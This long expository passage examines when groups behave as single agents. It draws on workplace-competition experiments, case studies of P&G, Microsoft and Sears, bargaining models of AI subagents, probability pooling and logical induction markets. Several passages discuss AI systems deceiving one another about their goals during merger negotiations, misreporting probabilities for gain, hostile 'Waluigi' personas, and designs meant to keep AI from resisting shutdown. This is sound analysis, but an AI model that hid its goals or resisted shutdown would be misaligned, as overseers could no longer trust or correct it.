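*Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) reports an experiment on this question with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. The packers worked in groups of three and had three minutes to fill a basket with tomatoes. A basket's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a rating for the quality of the packing, and the highest score in each group won. The winner earned 200, 500 or 800 rupees more than each of the other two, but the group's total was always 1,400 rupees. In some sessions an outside expert scored the baskets, and in others the packers scored each other's.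 The expert also secretly scored the baskets that packers judged, which showed how far they had marked each other down.

Each packer worked under two different gaps and then chose one of them for a last round:

| Gaps compared (rupees) | Expert's scores when the expert judged | Expert's scores when packers judged | Chose the smaller gap, expert judging | Chose the smaller gap, packers judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
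| 200 and 500 | 78.4 and 78.4 | 75.7 and 82.3 | 1.1% | 43.3% |
| 200 and 800 | 73.3 and 87.1 | 72.3 and 74.2 | 0% | 91.1% |
| 500 and 800 | 72.2 and 82.7 | 68.1 and 71.4 | 0% | 76.7% |

When packers judged each other, the largest gap brought no statistically significant gain in real performance. They worked faster but packed less carefully, and they marked down their rivals' quality much more than their tomato counts, perhaps because a low quality rating is harder to disprove. When the expert judged, almost everyone chose the larger gap, which suggests they had been avoiding sabotage rather than competition. In a further test they still avoided the contest with the larger gap, although it paid each group 1,750 rupees in total, compared with 1,050 for the one with the smaller gap.

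The results are less uniform than this contrast suggests. Moving from 200 to 500 rupees raised performance when packers judged but not when the expert did, the opposite of what one would expect. Other differences may also have affected the comparison, because packers judged sessions in December 2023, while the expert judged sessions in June and November 2024 with people from other villages.

The packers in the experiment distorted the information that decided who won, but they didn't damage any tomatoes. In roughly 30% to 40% of the groups, their ranking differed from the expert's. A company that promoted people on such rankings would be acting on false beliefs about its own staff, however well it carried out the promotions.

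Competition may not be necessary to make people work hard. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) found that a large tournament prize increased work time and effort by over 80%, but a smaller prize, or paying people for each piece of work, increased them about as much.

### Procter & Gamble's competing brands

For most of a century, Procter & Gamble, an American maker of household goods, has encouraged its own brands to compete with each other. Its Camay soap, for example, competed with Ivory, its older and better-known soap. In 1931 Neil McElroy, who worked on Camay's advertising, proposed in a memo that every brand should have a team responsible for its sales. Procter & Gamble adopted the idea, and many other companies copied it.

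In this system k was fairly small. A team's success depended mainly on shoppers, and one brand's managers had few ways to spoil another brand's product or advertising. Camay's managers could beat Ivory most easily by selling more soap. Headquarters also kept control of research, factories and the overall budget.

Still, the rivalry led brands to duplicate each other's work and fight over the same resources. In 1987 the company put managers in charge of whole categories of similar products, above the brand teams. Competition was also only part of the reason the company grew, since it had strong research laboratories and advertised early and heavily on radio and television.

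The clearest sign that Procter & Gamble acted as one agent is its launch of Tide in 1946. Tide, a synthetic detergent, cleaned better than soap powder and took customers from the company's own soap brands. If the managers of those brands had been able to veto new products, they would have had good reason to stop it. Headquarters accepted the soap brands' losses because it expected the company as a whole to gain.

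### Ranking employees at Microsoft

Microsoft used to grade its employees on a fixed curve, a practice known as *stack ranking*. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald wrote in *Vanity Fair* in 2012 that a manager with ten people had to give two of them a top review and one a poor review, even if all ten had done excellent work. One engineer told Eichenwald that people openly sabotaged each other's efforts, and that he had learned to be polite while withholding just enough information to stay ahead of his colleagues.

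Here k was much larger than at Procter & Gamble, because employees had to outrank the same people who needed their help. Software teams depend on shared knowledge, and keeping quiet about a problem takes little effort and is hard to detect, so c was probably low. By the formula, bigger rewards for rank could easily have lowered output.

Rivalry between Microsoft's divisions may have done as much harm as rivalry between individuals. Dick Brass, a former vice president, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2010 that the head of the Office division disliked the tablet computer Brass's group was developing and refused to adapt Office to work properly on it. He also said other divisions delayed his team's technology for making text easier to read on screens, and that one executive offered to support it only if he could take over the programme and its staff. Microsoft replied that the technology had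 ended up in every copy of Windows. Brass had grievances, as did Eichenwald's sources, so their accounts are better evidence that such conflicts happened than of how often they did.

Stack ranking can't explain all of Microsoft's failures in these years. The company made most of its money from Windows and Office, which gave it a reason to neglect products that might replace them, and Apple and Google would have been strong competitors in phones however Microsoft was organized. It is also hard to tell how much ending the ranking helped. Microsoft dropped it in November 2013 and then grew rapidly, but it also got a new chief executive within three months and put much more money into cloud computing, a business it had entered years before.

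Microsoft clearly remained an agent. Between its 2000 and 2013 financial years, its annual revenue rose from about $23 billion to $78 billion, and it launched new versions of its main products, fought lawsuits and bought other companies. It was less effective when one division had to give something up for another to succeed. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, says that companies usually choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would, and that neither companies nor individual people pursue goals with perfect consistency. Missing the tablet market is therefore no better evidence against Microsoft's agency than a bad career decision is against a person's.

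### Sears divided into rival units

Sears, once the largest retailer in the United States, went further than either company. In 2008 its chairman, the investor Eddie Lampert, reorganised it into separate units, which eventually numbered more than 30, each with its own president and profit figures. He hoped managers would make better decisions than a central office if they ran their units like independent businesses and dealt with each other through prices and contracts.

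The journalist Mina Kimes, who interviewed dozens of former executives for *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2013, reported that units began fighting over space in the weekly advertising leaflet, which ended up showing screwdrivers next to lingerie. She also reported that the appliance unit had to pay fees to the unit that owned Kenmore, Sears's own appliance brand, and could therefore earn more by promoting other manufacturers' products.

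The appliance managers followed the rules Lampert had set, and those rules rewarded them for weakening one of the company's best-known brands. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, splitting a company into separate firms, each with its own capital and chief executive, can cure misdirected investment. Sears gave its units separate profits, but they still shared stores, customers and a reputation, so they could harm each other in ways that Camay and Ivory couldn't.

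Sears was in trouble before the reorganisation. Walmart had overtaken it by the early 1990s, and Kmart, which Lampert merged with it in 2005, had already been through bankruptcy. The combined company's revenue fell from $53 billion in 2006 to under $51 billion in 2007, before the new structure existed. Under Lampert, Sears also spent much less on its stores than its competitors, while spending about $6 billion on buying back its own shares. It then faced the financial crisis and the growth of online shopping. J.C. Penney, a rival department store chain without such a structure, went bankrupt in 2020. The Kenmore fees and the leaflet can be traced to competition between units, but nobody knows how much of the fall in sales they caused.

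Of the three companies, Sears came closest to losing its agency in its main business. Assuming that the company wanted to sell Kenmore refrigerators would have led to poor predictions about what its own appliance department promoted. Each unit's profit figures would have been a better guide. But treating Sears as one agent that needed cash would have predicted its financial decisions quite well. It sold its Craftsman tool brand in 2017 for about $900 million, whatever the managers of its remaining units might have preferred. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2018, creditors could still pursue a single company for debts that no individual unit had chosen to take on.

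## Whether rival subagents can merge into one agent by bargaining

The managers of Sears's units answered to a chairman who could sell their brands without their consent. Independent rivals have nobody above them, so they must agree on the terms themselves to become a single agent. Some researchers who study AI agents expect rational rivals to create a new agent that pursues a mixture of their goals. Others expect them to keep their separate goals and agree only on rules for making decisions together.

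### Harsanyi's theorem and ten cakes

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 limits what the mixture can be. It assumes that the members and the group are all *expected utility maximisers*, which means that they judge a gamble by the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that they agree on those probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect its choices, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

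U = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that this leaves some rivals with only bad options. Suppose Alice and Bob want to merge into one agent that will divide ten cakes. Each wants as much cake as possible and values the tenth cake as much as the first.

The merged agent could give Alice and Bob five cakes each, or toss a coin and give the winner all ten. Both expect five cakes either way, so they are indifferent, and by Harsanyi's assumption the merged agent must be indifferent too. It values the coin toss at the average of its values for "all to Alice" and "all to Bob", and an average can't be higher than both. So the merged agent can't prefer the even split to both extremes.

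If the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, it will give every cake to whichever of them has more weight. With equal weights, it considers every division equally good, so it would accept a stranger's offer of one extra crumb on condition that Bob gets everything. Alice and Bob might want their merged agent to value fairness between them, but no weighted sum of their utilities includes that value.

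Rival subagents could agree to toss a coin for control of the merged agent. But if the group prefers the toss to both of its possible results, it is no longer an expected utility maximiser, and whoever loses will want to break the agreement. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, whose work influenced Ngo, responds by rejecting the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, which requires an agent's ranking of two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Garrabrant thinks rational agents should be able to keep values such as fairness because they agreed to them earlier.

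A commenter objected that people who really valued every cake equally would not mind an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose a kitchen can bake either twelve cakes of whichever kind is easier that day or ten of the other kind, and Alice's and Bob's favourites are equally likely to be the easier one. If they always split the oven time evenly, one gets six cakes and the other five, an average of 5.5 each. If the merged agent bakes only the easier kind, each gets twelve cakes half the time and none the other half, an average of six, so both gain on average.

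The problem also disappears when each extra cake is worth less to a person than the one before. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, the equally weighted sum of utilities is highest when each gets five. That sum is about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 when one person gets all ten.

Ngo accepted these points but replied that such deals fail once the bargaining is even slightly less ideal. One reason is that agents usually have to ask each other what they want, and some may lie. In the square-root example, if Alice claims that cake gives her twice as much utility as it does, the merged agent will give her eight cakes and Bob two.

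### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo therefore suggests that rivals look for an incentive-compatible procedure, such as the "I cut, you choose" rule for dividing a cake. If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, she is sure to get half of its value to her. Bob takes the piece he prefers, so he gets at least half of its value to him. Neither has to trust the other or reveal their preferences.

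The rule doesn't always reward an honest cut. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, and Alice likes both equally but knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put just over half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob will take the chocolate piece, leaving her with almost three-quarters of the cake's value to her. But he still gets more than half of what he values, and a suspicious rival cares more about that protection than about whether Alice was honest.

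Few decisions resemble cutting a cake, so Ngo lists other procedures. Each subagent could control one type of decision, or they could vote between two options, choose a decision-maker at random, or let one of them decide whom to put in charge. They could also use different methods for different questions. He thinks they would do better to bargain over procedures than over outcomes, because nobody can foresee every situation, and a procedure also covers the unforeseen ones. Przeworski gives much the same reason why political rivals hold elections instead of settling everything in a contract.

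Ngo admits that this kind of procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, even if all the subagents do. That would be a serious defect in an account of how they form an agent. He hopes that bargaining would often lead to a procedure in which prices in an internal prediction market serve as the group's beliefs and the results of votes on values serve as its goals. He offers no proof of this hypothesis.

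For votes on values, Ngo favours the *random ballot*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A form of this rule, the random dictator, stopped a country from behaving as one agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation. Ngo's subagents, however, can make deals before they vote. Suppose Alice gets a utility of 10 from her favourite plan and 0 from Bob's, Bob's utilities are the reverse, and a compromise gives each of them 7. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 5. If they agree to vote for the compromise, each is sure of 7, and the group will choose the same plan every time. But Ngo notes that each has a reason to start from an extreme position to win larger concessions.

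### The argument for a complete merger

Another commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that two AI systems would still do best to become a single utility maximiser. They would want a deal on the *Pareto frontier*, where neither can gain unless the other loses, because any other deal could be improved. If they can also toss coins to choose between plans, every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose the systems are Alice and Bob, and three plans give them utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), with Alice's listed first. With equal weights, the (7, 7) plan is best, because its total is 14 and the other totals are 10. Alice and Bob may haggle over the weights, but once they agree, they do best to build an agent that maximises that weighted sum.

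Ngo replied that rivals may have no safe way to build it. He compares a merger to a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. If they can't consult each other first, one may book a holiday while the other accepts extra work for the same week. They could avoid such mistakes by letting one spouse decide everything, if that spouse gave proper weight to the other's wishes. But someone with complete power has little reason to keep considering a powerless partner, so each would rather keep some control and accept the occasional mistake. Ngo thinks countries put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

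The commenter shows which agreement would be best if both sides could enforce it, whereas Ngo asks which agreement they can trust. The answers are the same if rivals can find a trustworthy way to hand over control. In one proposal, which a commenter traces to Tim Freeman, two AI systems supervise the construction of a replacement for one of them. Both check the replacement's code, and the original then shuts down and transfers its resources.

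Ngo thinks such a merger would work only if the code stated each system's goals explicitly, and nobody can simply read a neural network's goals from its code. The procedure could also reward threats. For example, a system might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then have itself rebuilt to make the claim true, because being angrier would strengthen its bargaining position. Defenders of the merger suggested that the other side could work out a system's original goals from records of its training, or that AI systems might learn to reveal their inner workings to each other in ways both could check. Ngo doubts that an AI could usually read the goals of an equally intelligent AI, because the one being examined can put as much intelligence into deception as the other puts into detecting it.

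Simple goals make a merger easier. Two companies can merge partly because both officially aim to increase the value of their shares, which gives them a common measure for the deal. Spain's kingdoms could unite through a royal marriage because the rulers' interests stood in for those of their subjects. A union that had to satisfy everyone in both kingdoms would have been much harder to negotiate. But the merged agent then neglects whatever the simple goal leaves out. One commenter worries that AI systems, and perhaps people, will face pressure to simplify their goals before they understand what they want, in order to join powerful coalitions.

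### Whether a coalition would last

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, argued against Ngo that a coalition of bargaining subagents is unstable because its members could pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything. The group would then be an ordinary utility maximiser. Wyeth thinks evolution and training favour agents that learn about the world and achieve goals, and that strong pressure of this kind tends to turn subagents into mere components.

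Wyeth's example is the Portuguese man o' war, a sea creature made up of many small organisms, some of which sting while others digest. They depend on each other so completely that a casual observer takes the colony for a single jellyfish. Wyeth also points out that a simple chess program can pursue a goal effectively without containing any subagents, so an agent doesn't have to be a coalition.

Ngo answered that picking a random leader is very wasteful. He is right about Alice and Bob's three plans, since a random leader gives them an expected utility of 5 each and the compromise gives them 7 each. But with the ten cakes, they lose nothing on average by picking a random leader, because no compromise gives them a larger total. Wyeth's prediction is therefore more plausible when the members' goals are directly opposed than when they could find a plan that suits them all fairly well.

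Przeworski argues that losers accept defeat because they might win a later election. Choosing a permanent leader by a single coin toss also removes that chance, which gives the loser more reason to rebel.

Ngo concedes that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes become dictatorships. He adds that such countries tend to be overtaken by those that remain democratic, so competition between coalitions may favour the more democratic ones. A commenter objected that democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century and may lose their advantage once AI can do most of the work that now makes citizens economically important. Neither claim is strong evidence about subagents, because the historical record is short and countries compete in ways that the parts of a mind do not.

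Coalitions also need something to make their agreements binding. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers an agent whose goals bargain with one another as it grows more intelligent. The later agent may find its earlier self's promises burdensome and foolish, and no court will enforce them. He suggests that it may keep them anyway, because if it breaks them, it has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. He calls this idea speculative. He also cites the United States as a coalition that has long balanced states' rights against the benefits of central power. But that coalition broke apart in 1861 and was reunited by military force, so its survival is not good evidence that bargains can last without enforcement.

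The disagreement is partly about which agents each theory is meant to describe. Ngo expects that with enough planning ability, coalitional agents would behave like ideal utility maximisers. The chess program Stockfish, for example, can ignore the usual rules of good play because it has calculated so many moves ahead. An agent that can't calculate real-world outcomes so precisely benefits from a subagent that distrusts clever plans, even if that subagent can't explain what is wrong with them. Ngo thinks even AI systems well beyond human intelligence will benefit from such a subagent. Wyeth later became less confident that standard theories of rational belief give a complete account of intelligence, but was still not convinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

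### A committee that nobody can cheat

A coalition can protect its members by giving each of them a veto. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) describes a committee of two that orders pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Both will agree to add either topping to a plain cheese pizza, and then to add the other topping as well. But the first member will veto a change from pepperoni to mushrooms, and the second will veto the reverse.

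This committee keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, even if somebody offers it a small payment to swap. An indifferent agent would accept the payment, so the committee isn't indifferent. Its preferences are *incomplete*, which means they leave some pairs of options unranked, and no utility function over pizzas describes them. A government with several veto players behaves the same way when it keeps its existing level of defence spending.

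Economists often argue that an agent without a utility function will waste its resources, as a parliament with cyclic preferences would by paying for a series of changes that left it where it started. Wentworth's committee can't waste its resources this way, because it accepts a change only if no member loses by it. After any number of changes, every member is at least as well off as at the start.

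Wentworth also shows that a suitable committee of utility maximisers with vetoes can represent any agent whose preferences contain no such loops, though some agents need larger committees than others. He suggests that human behaviour may approximate that of such a committee. But if an observer can describe a stubborn individual as a committee, committee-like behaviour alone doesn't prove that the individual has separate parts.

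An agent can also avoid losses but still miss available gains. The AI researcher Nate Soares (2023) gives an example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. If an agent can swap a mushroom for a pepper and a pepper for two mushrooms, making both swaps would leave it one mushroom ahead, so it should not refuse both. But if a committee has one member who wants only mushrooms and another who wants only peppers, each will veto the swap that gives up the food they want, and the committee will not get the extra mushroom.

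### Trading away vetoes

Soares persuaded Wentworth that the members of such a committee would not keep their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain why with two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive several random offers to exchange their pizza for another, and either can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom, John will veto anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David will veto pepperoni. John could promise to accept anchovy in exchange for mushroom if David promises to accept pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. Together, they would then rank all five toppings in a single order and act like one person with a utility function.

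Suppose David and John start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The table shows how many of the 64 possible sequences of offers end with each topping, and the average utility they get.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
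| Both make the promise | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John promises, David promises with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

When both make the promise, John gains much more than David. With other offers David might even lose, for instance if chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni were more common. So Wentworth and Lorell add a lottery before the first offer to decide who is bound by a promise. In this example, John always gives up his veto, and David does so two-thirds of the time. Sequences then end with anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that, on average, three end with pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both prefer that, and they gain equally.

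The argument's general conclusion is that members with vetoes have an incentive to make contracts until they act as a single utility maximiser. A committee with vetoes would then be only a temporary stage between separate agents and a complete merger.

But the contract has to be enforceable. If they have an anchovy pizza and somebody offers them pepperoni, David does better by breaking his promise, since anchovy gives him 3 and pepperoni gives him 2. Ngo raised the same problem about power, and the pizza example doesn't solve it. When parties in a coalition government trade their vetoes in a written agreement, they rely on each other's need for future deals to enforce it. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the bargaining could break down. They also say that members with different expectations about future offers might find no contract that appeals to both, although bets or insurance could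 perhaps make up for this.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the conclusion for another reason. He had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that would not resist shutdown, and the argument about contracts implies that such preferences would tend to disappear. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, he objects that the gain from a contract depends on the agent following a short-sighted rule, which is to refuse any exchange that even one member considers worse than what the agent has now. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss without completing them by following a different rule, the Caprice Rule.

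For example, an agent that has a mushroom pizza and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni can plan to accept both trades. It ends up with pepperoni, which both of its subagents prefer to mushroom, without having to rank anchovy against either. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the subagents in their model are oddly inconsistent, because they consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. They note that this could make sense if a designer or evolution had chosen the agent's preferences in advance.

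Thornley's objection is convincing for a single mind that can carry out its own plans, but less so for two rivals. After they accept anchovy, David can still veto pepperoni, so John has no reason to agree to the plan unless something binds David to its last step.

### Pooling goals in the form of probabilities

The bargains discussed so far combine utilities or share out control. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) studies another way of merging, in which an agent's beliefs also serve as its goals. It represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes and treats it as favouring the outcomes it considers likely. For example, a subagent that expects the merged agent to drink tea 90% of the time counts as strongly wanting tea. This suits a language model better than a person, because the model acts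 by choosing words and its probabilities for the next word determine what it does, whereas people often expect things they dread.

In this model, an agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because training usually rewards a language model for giving high log-probability to the text it sees. Adding up the members' weighted utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and turning the result back into probabilities gives a *logarithmic pool*:

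P(o) = P<sub>1</sub>(o)<sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × P<sub>n</sub>(o)<sup>β<sub>n</sub></sup> / Z

Here P<sub>i</sub>(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, and β<sub>i</sub> is that member's weight. The weights add up to one, and Z rescales the pooled probabilities so that they do too. The pool is a weighted geometric mean of the members' probabilities. With two equally weighted members, the pooled probability of an outcome is the square root of the product of their probabilities, rescaled by Z.

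Members in effect keep a veto, since the pool gives no chance to an outcome that any of them considers impossible. To see whether member i gains from joining, Lee and colleagues compare its average utility under the pool with its average utility under its own probabilities:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>o</sub> (P(o) − P<sub>i</sub>(o)) log P<sub>i</sub>(o)

If this *welfare gap* is positive, the member does better in the pool than it would if outcomes simply followed its own probabilities.

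Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, two members who disagree can't both gain from pooling their probabilities. If one gives tea a 90% chance and the other 60%, the pooled probability lies between the two. Both favour tea, so the first member loses. If one favours tea and the other coffee, pooling moves the probability away from what each wants, and both lose. With three or more outcomes, it is possible for everyone to gain.

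Suppose two equally weighted subagents both like tea best, but one has coffee as its second choice and the other has juice. The probabilities below are for tea, coffee and juice in that order, and the welfare gap is the same for both subagents:

| Liking for tea | Coffee subagent | Juice subagent | Pool | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | (0.918, 0.041, 0.041) | +0.016 |
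| Moderate | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | (0.556, 0.222, 0.222) | −0.157 |

In both cases the pool makes tea more likely than either subagent does alone, because a geometric mean gives little weight to options the members disagree about. When the liking for tea is strong, the coffee subagent gains 0.044 from the added probability of tea and loses 0.029 because some probability shifts from coffee to juice. When the liking for tea is moderate, the subagent gains only 0.012 from the added probability of tea, because it likes coffee nearly as much as tea, and loses 0.169 because much more probability shifts from coffee to juice.

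An ordinary average of the members' probabilities can never benefit everyone in this way. It amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide. With the strong liking for tea, the average is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which gives the coffee subagent more juice and no extra tea, so its welfare falls by 0.042. More generally, a member can gain only if the group is more decided than that member is alone. Averaging different opinions makes the group less decided than its members typically are, so at least one member must lose.

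The two pools for tea, coffee and juice are equally coherent. Each is a consistent set of probabilities that the whole could act on, even though the parts gain from one pool and lose from the other. A whole can therefore be coherent without mutual benefit, like the state that kept a wealthy province against the province's interests. Mutual benefit may matter more for stability, because subagents that lose by belonging have a reason to leave if they can. The theorems don't establish this, since they compare fixed sets of probabilities and don't model the decision to leave.

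The welfare gap is also a stricter test than ordinary mutual benefit. It compares the pool with a situation in which outcomes follow the member's own probabilities, as if it alone controlled the whole. But a subagent that leaves may have to fight the other for the kettle and get less of every drink. The pair with a moderate liking for tea might then be better off together, despite the loss of 0.157.

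According to another of the theorems, for some sets of members, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Even when a member gains, some of its own parts may not. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person who benefits from joining a productive group, although the part of that person that wants to sleep does not. Similarly, a region may gain from joining a state while one of the region's political parties loses, so an agreement that satisfies everyone at one level may create opposition at the level below.

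The paper applies the model to the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make it easier to bring out a hostile character. Suppose trainers give a helpful persona more weight but keep the language model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues prove that some opposed persona must then also gain weight, provided the trainers don't reduce the weight of other helpful ones. This is largely because something has to cancel out the extra helpfulness to keep the overall behaviour nearly the same. They caution that the personas in their model need not correspond to identifiable parts of a real network.

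The pool also assumes that the members' probabilities are genuine, but an agent that reported its own could gain by lying. In the moderate case, suppose the coffee subagent reports (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) instead of its true (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The pool becomes about (0.64, 0.28, 0.08). By its true probabilities, the coffee subagent now gains 0.058 instead of losing 0.157, while the juice subagent's loss grows to 0.222. Parts of a single neural network may have no opportunity to misreport their probabilities, but separate AI systems negotiating a merger would have one.

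## How self-interested traders can produce coherent beliefs and choices

Rivals who bargain have to reach agreements and find a way to enforce them. In a market, they can combine their information without negotiating, because each only decides what to buy and sell at the current price. Ngo hoped these prices could serve as a coalition's beliefs. For that to work, trading for private profit would have to remove contradictions that no trader cares about.

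### Profiting from a contradiction

Suppose a market sells shares in the claim "it will rain tomorrow" and in its negation. A share pays 1 if its claim is true and nothing otherwise, so its price works as a probability. If both shares cost 0.60, the prices are inconsistent, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A trader who sells one of each collects 1.20 and pays out exactly 1 whether or not it rains, so she earns 0.20 either way.

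Other traders want the same profit, and their sales push the prices down. If each share costs 0.40, traders gain by buying both, which pushes the prices up. The opportunity for profit disappears only when the prices add up to 1. The traders make the market consistent, though each wants only money.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

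The three judges in the builder's case contradicted themselves as a group. Suppose the court had instead priced each statement at the share of judges who accept it: two-thirds for "the contract is valid", two-thirds for "the builder did not do what it required" and one-third for "the builder must pay". No trader could make a certain profit from these prices, because they are the average of three consistent opinions. But the contradiction returns when the court has to turn each price into a yes or a no.

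The Dutch book argument also sets too high a standard for anyone who can't work out every consequence of what they believe. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, and the laws of probability require people to be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can therefore win money from anyone who hasn't.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakened the requirement to suit reasoners with limited time. Its market sells shares in mathematical statements, while a separate process slowly publishes proofs. The traders are computer programs that must decide on their orders reasonably quickly. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

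For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than the 4.50 it spent on the first nine days. From then on it gains 0.50 every day, so the trader exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer could run a market that nobody exploits. Each day it would do the following:

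1. Add one more program to the list of traders. Every program states how much it would buy or sell at each possible price.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any order that could lose more than the budget in a case the published proofs haven't ruled out.
3. Add up all the orders as if they came from one large firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets.
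4. Find prices at which this firm can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. On day n the limit is 1/2<sup>n</sup>.

The last step works because a trader's orders must change smoothly with prices. If a trader would buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60, it will do neither at some price in between. Without this condition, a statement such as "this statement is true only if its price is below 0.50" would have no stable price, because traders would buy it just below 0.50 and sell it at 0.50 or above.

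The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to no more than 1, so the firm can't gain more than 1 in total. The weights and budgets limit the firm's losses from losing traders to 2 in total. If any trader could gain without limit, its winnings would eventually outweigh those losses, and the firm would gain without limit too. Since it can't, no trader exploits the market.

Consistency follows from the same kind of trade as in the rain example. If the price of a statement kept moving up and down by some minimum amount, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must settle. If the settled prices of a statement and its negation added up to more than 1, a trader could profit by selling both every day forever. In the limit, the prices therefore obey all the laws of probability, with provable statements at 1 and disprovable ones at 0.

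### What "in the limit" leaves open

The prices can still be inconsistent on any particular day. For example, a market could be certain until next year both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, then become consistent. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still meet the definition, because no trader can win an unlimited amount in a finite number of days.

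Garrabrant and colleagues do show that a logical inductor learns patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer to run on each larger input. Once n is large enough, the market will price the claim "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" near 1 by day n, even if running the program to check would take centuries. The result again gives no bound on how large n must be.

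Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to come close to 1. Such an algorithm could be used to work out whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do. They call their method theoretically interesting but impractical. For a parliament that has to pass a budget this year, their results show that private profit pushes beliefs towards consistency, but not how far beliefs will have moved by the vote.

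### Bidding for control

A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, and it takes no actions, so it meets only the first of List's three conditions for agency. Making it choose well takes more than picking the best action according to the prices, because nobody observes what the other actions would have brought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this difficulty by having the agent learn only from the rewards it receives.

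Their agent faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It contains many *hypotheses*, simple programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. In an auction before each decision, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward.

Suppose option A always pays 0.6 and option B always pays 0.4. An accurate hypothesis recommends A and promises 0.6, while an overoptimistic one recommends B and promises 0.9. Both start with a wealth of 1. The overoptimistic hypothesis wins the first auction, pays 0.9 and receives 0.4, which leaves it with only 0.5 to bid. The accurate hypothesis therefore wins the next auction with 0.6 and breaks even. A hypothesis that promised 0.5 for A would profit if it won, but the accurate one outbids it.

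The auctioneer also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, so that one bad run doesn't exclude it forever. In round n, hypothesis number i might receive 1/(n × i<sup>2</sup>). By round 1,000, all the allowances together total less than 0.002 per round, but each hypothesis can still accumulate enough for another test.

Oesterheld and colleagues define a *boundedly rational inductive agent* by two requirements. First, its estimates e<sub>t</sub> must not exceed its rewards r<sub>t</sub> on average in the long run:

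(1/T) Σ<sub>t≤T</sub> (e<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t</sub>) ≤ 0 as T → ∞

Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it and have evidence for ignoring it. The total of r<sub>t</sub> − h<sub>t</sub> over the tests, where h<sub>t</sub> is the promised reward, must fall without limit. The auction satisfies both requirements.

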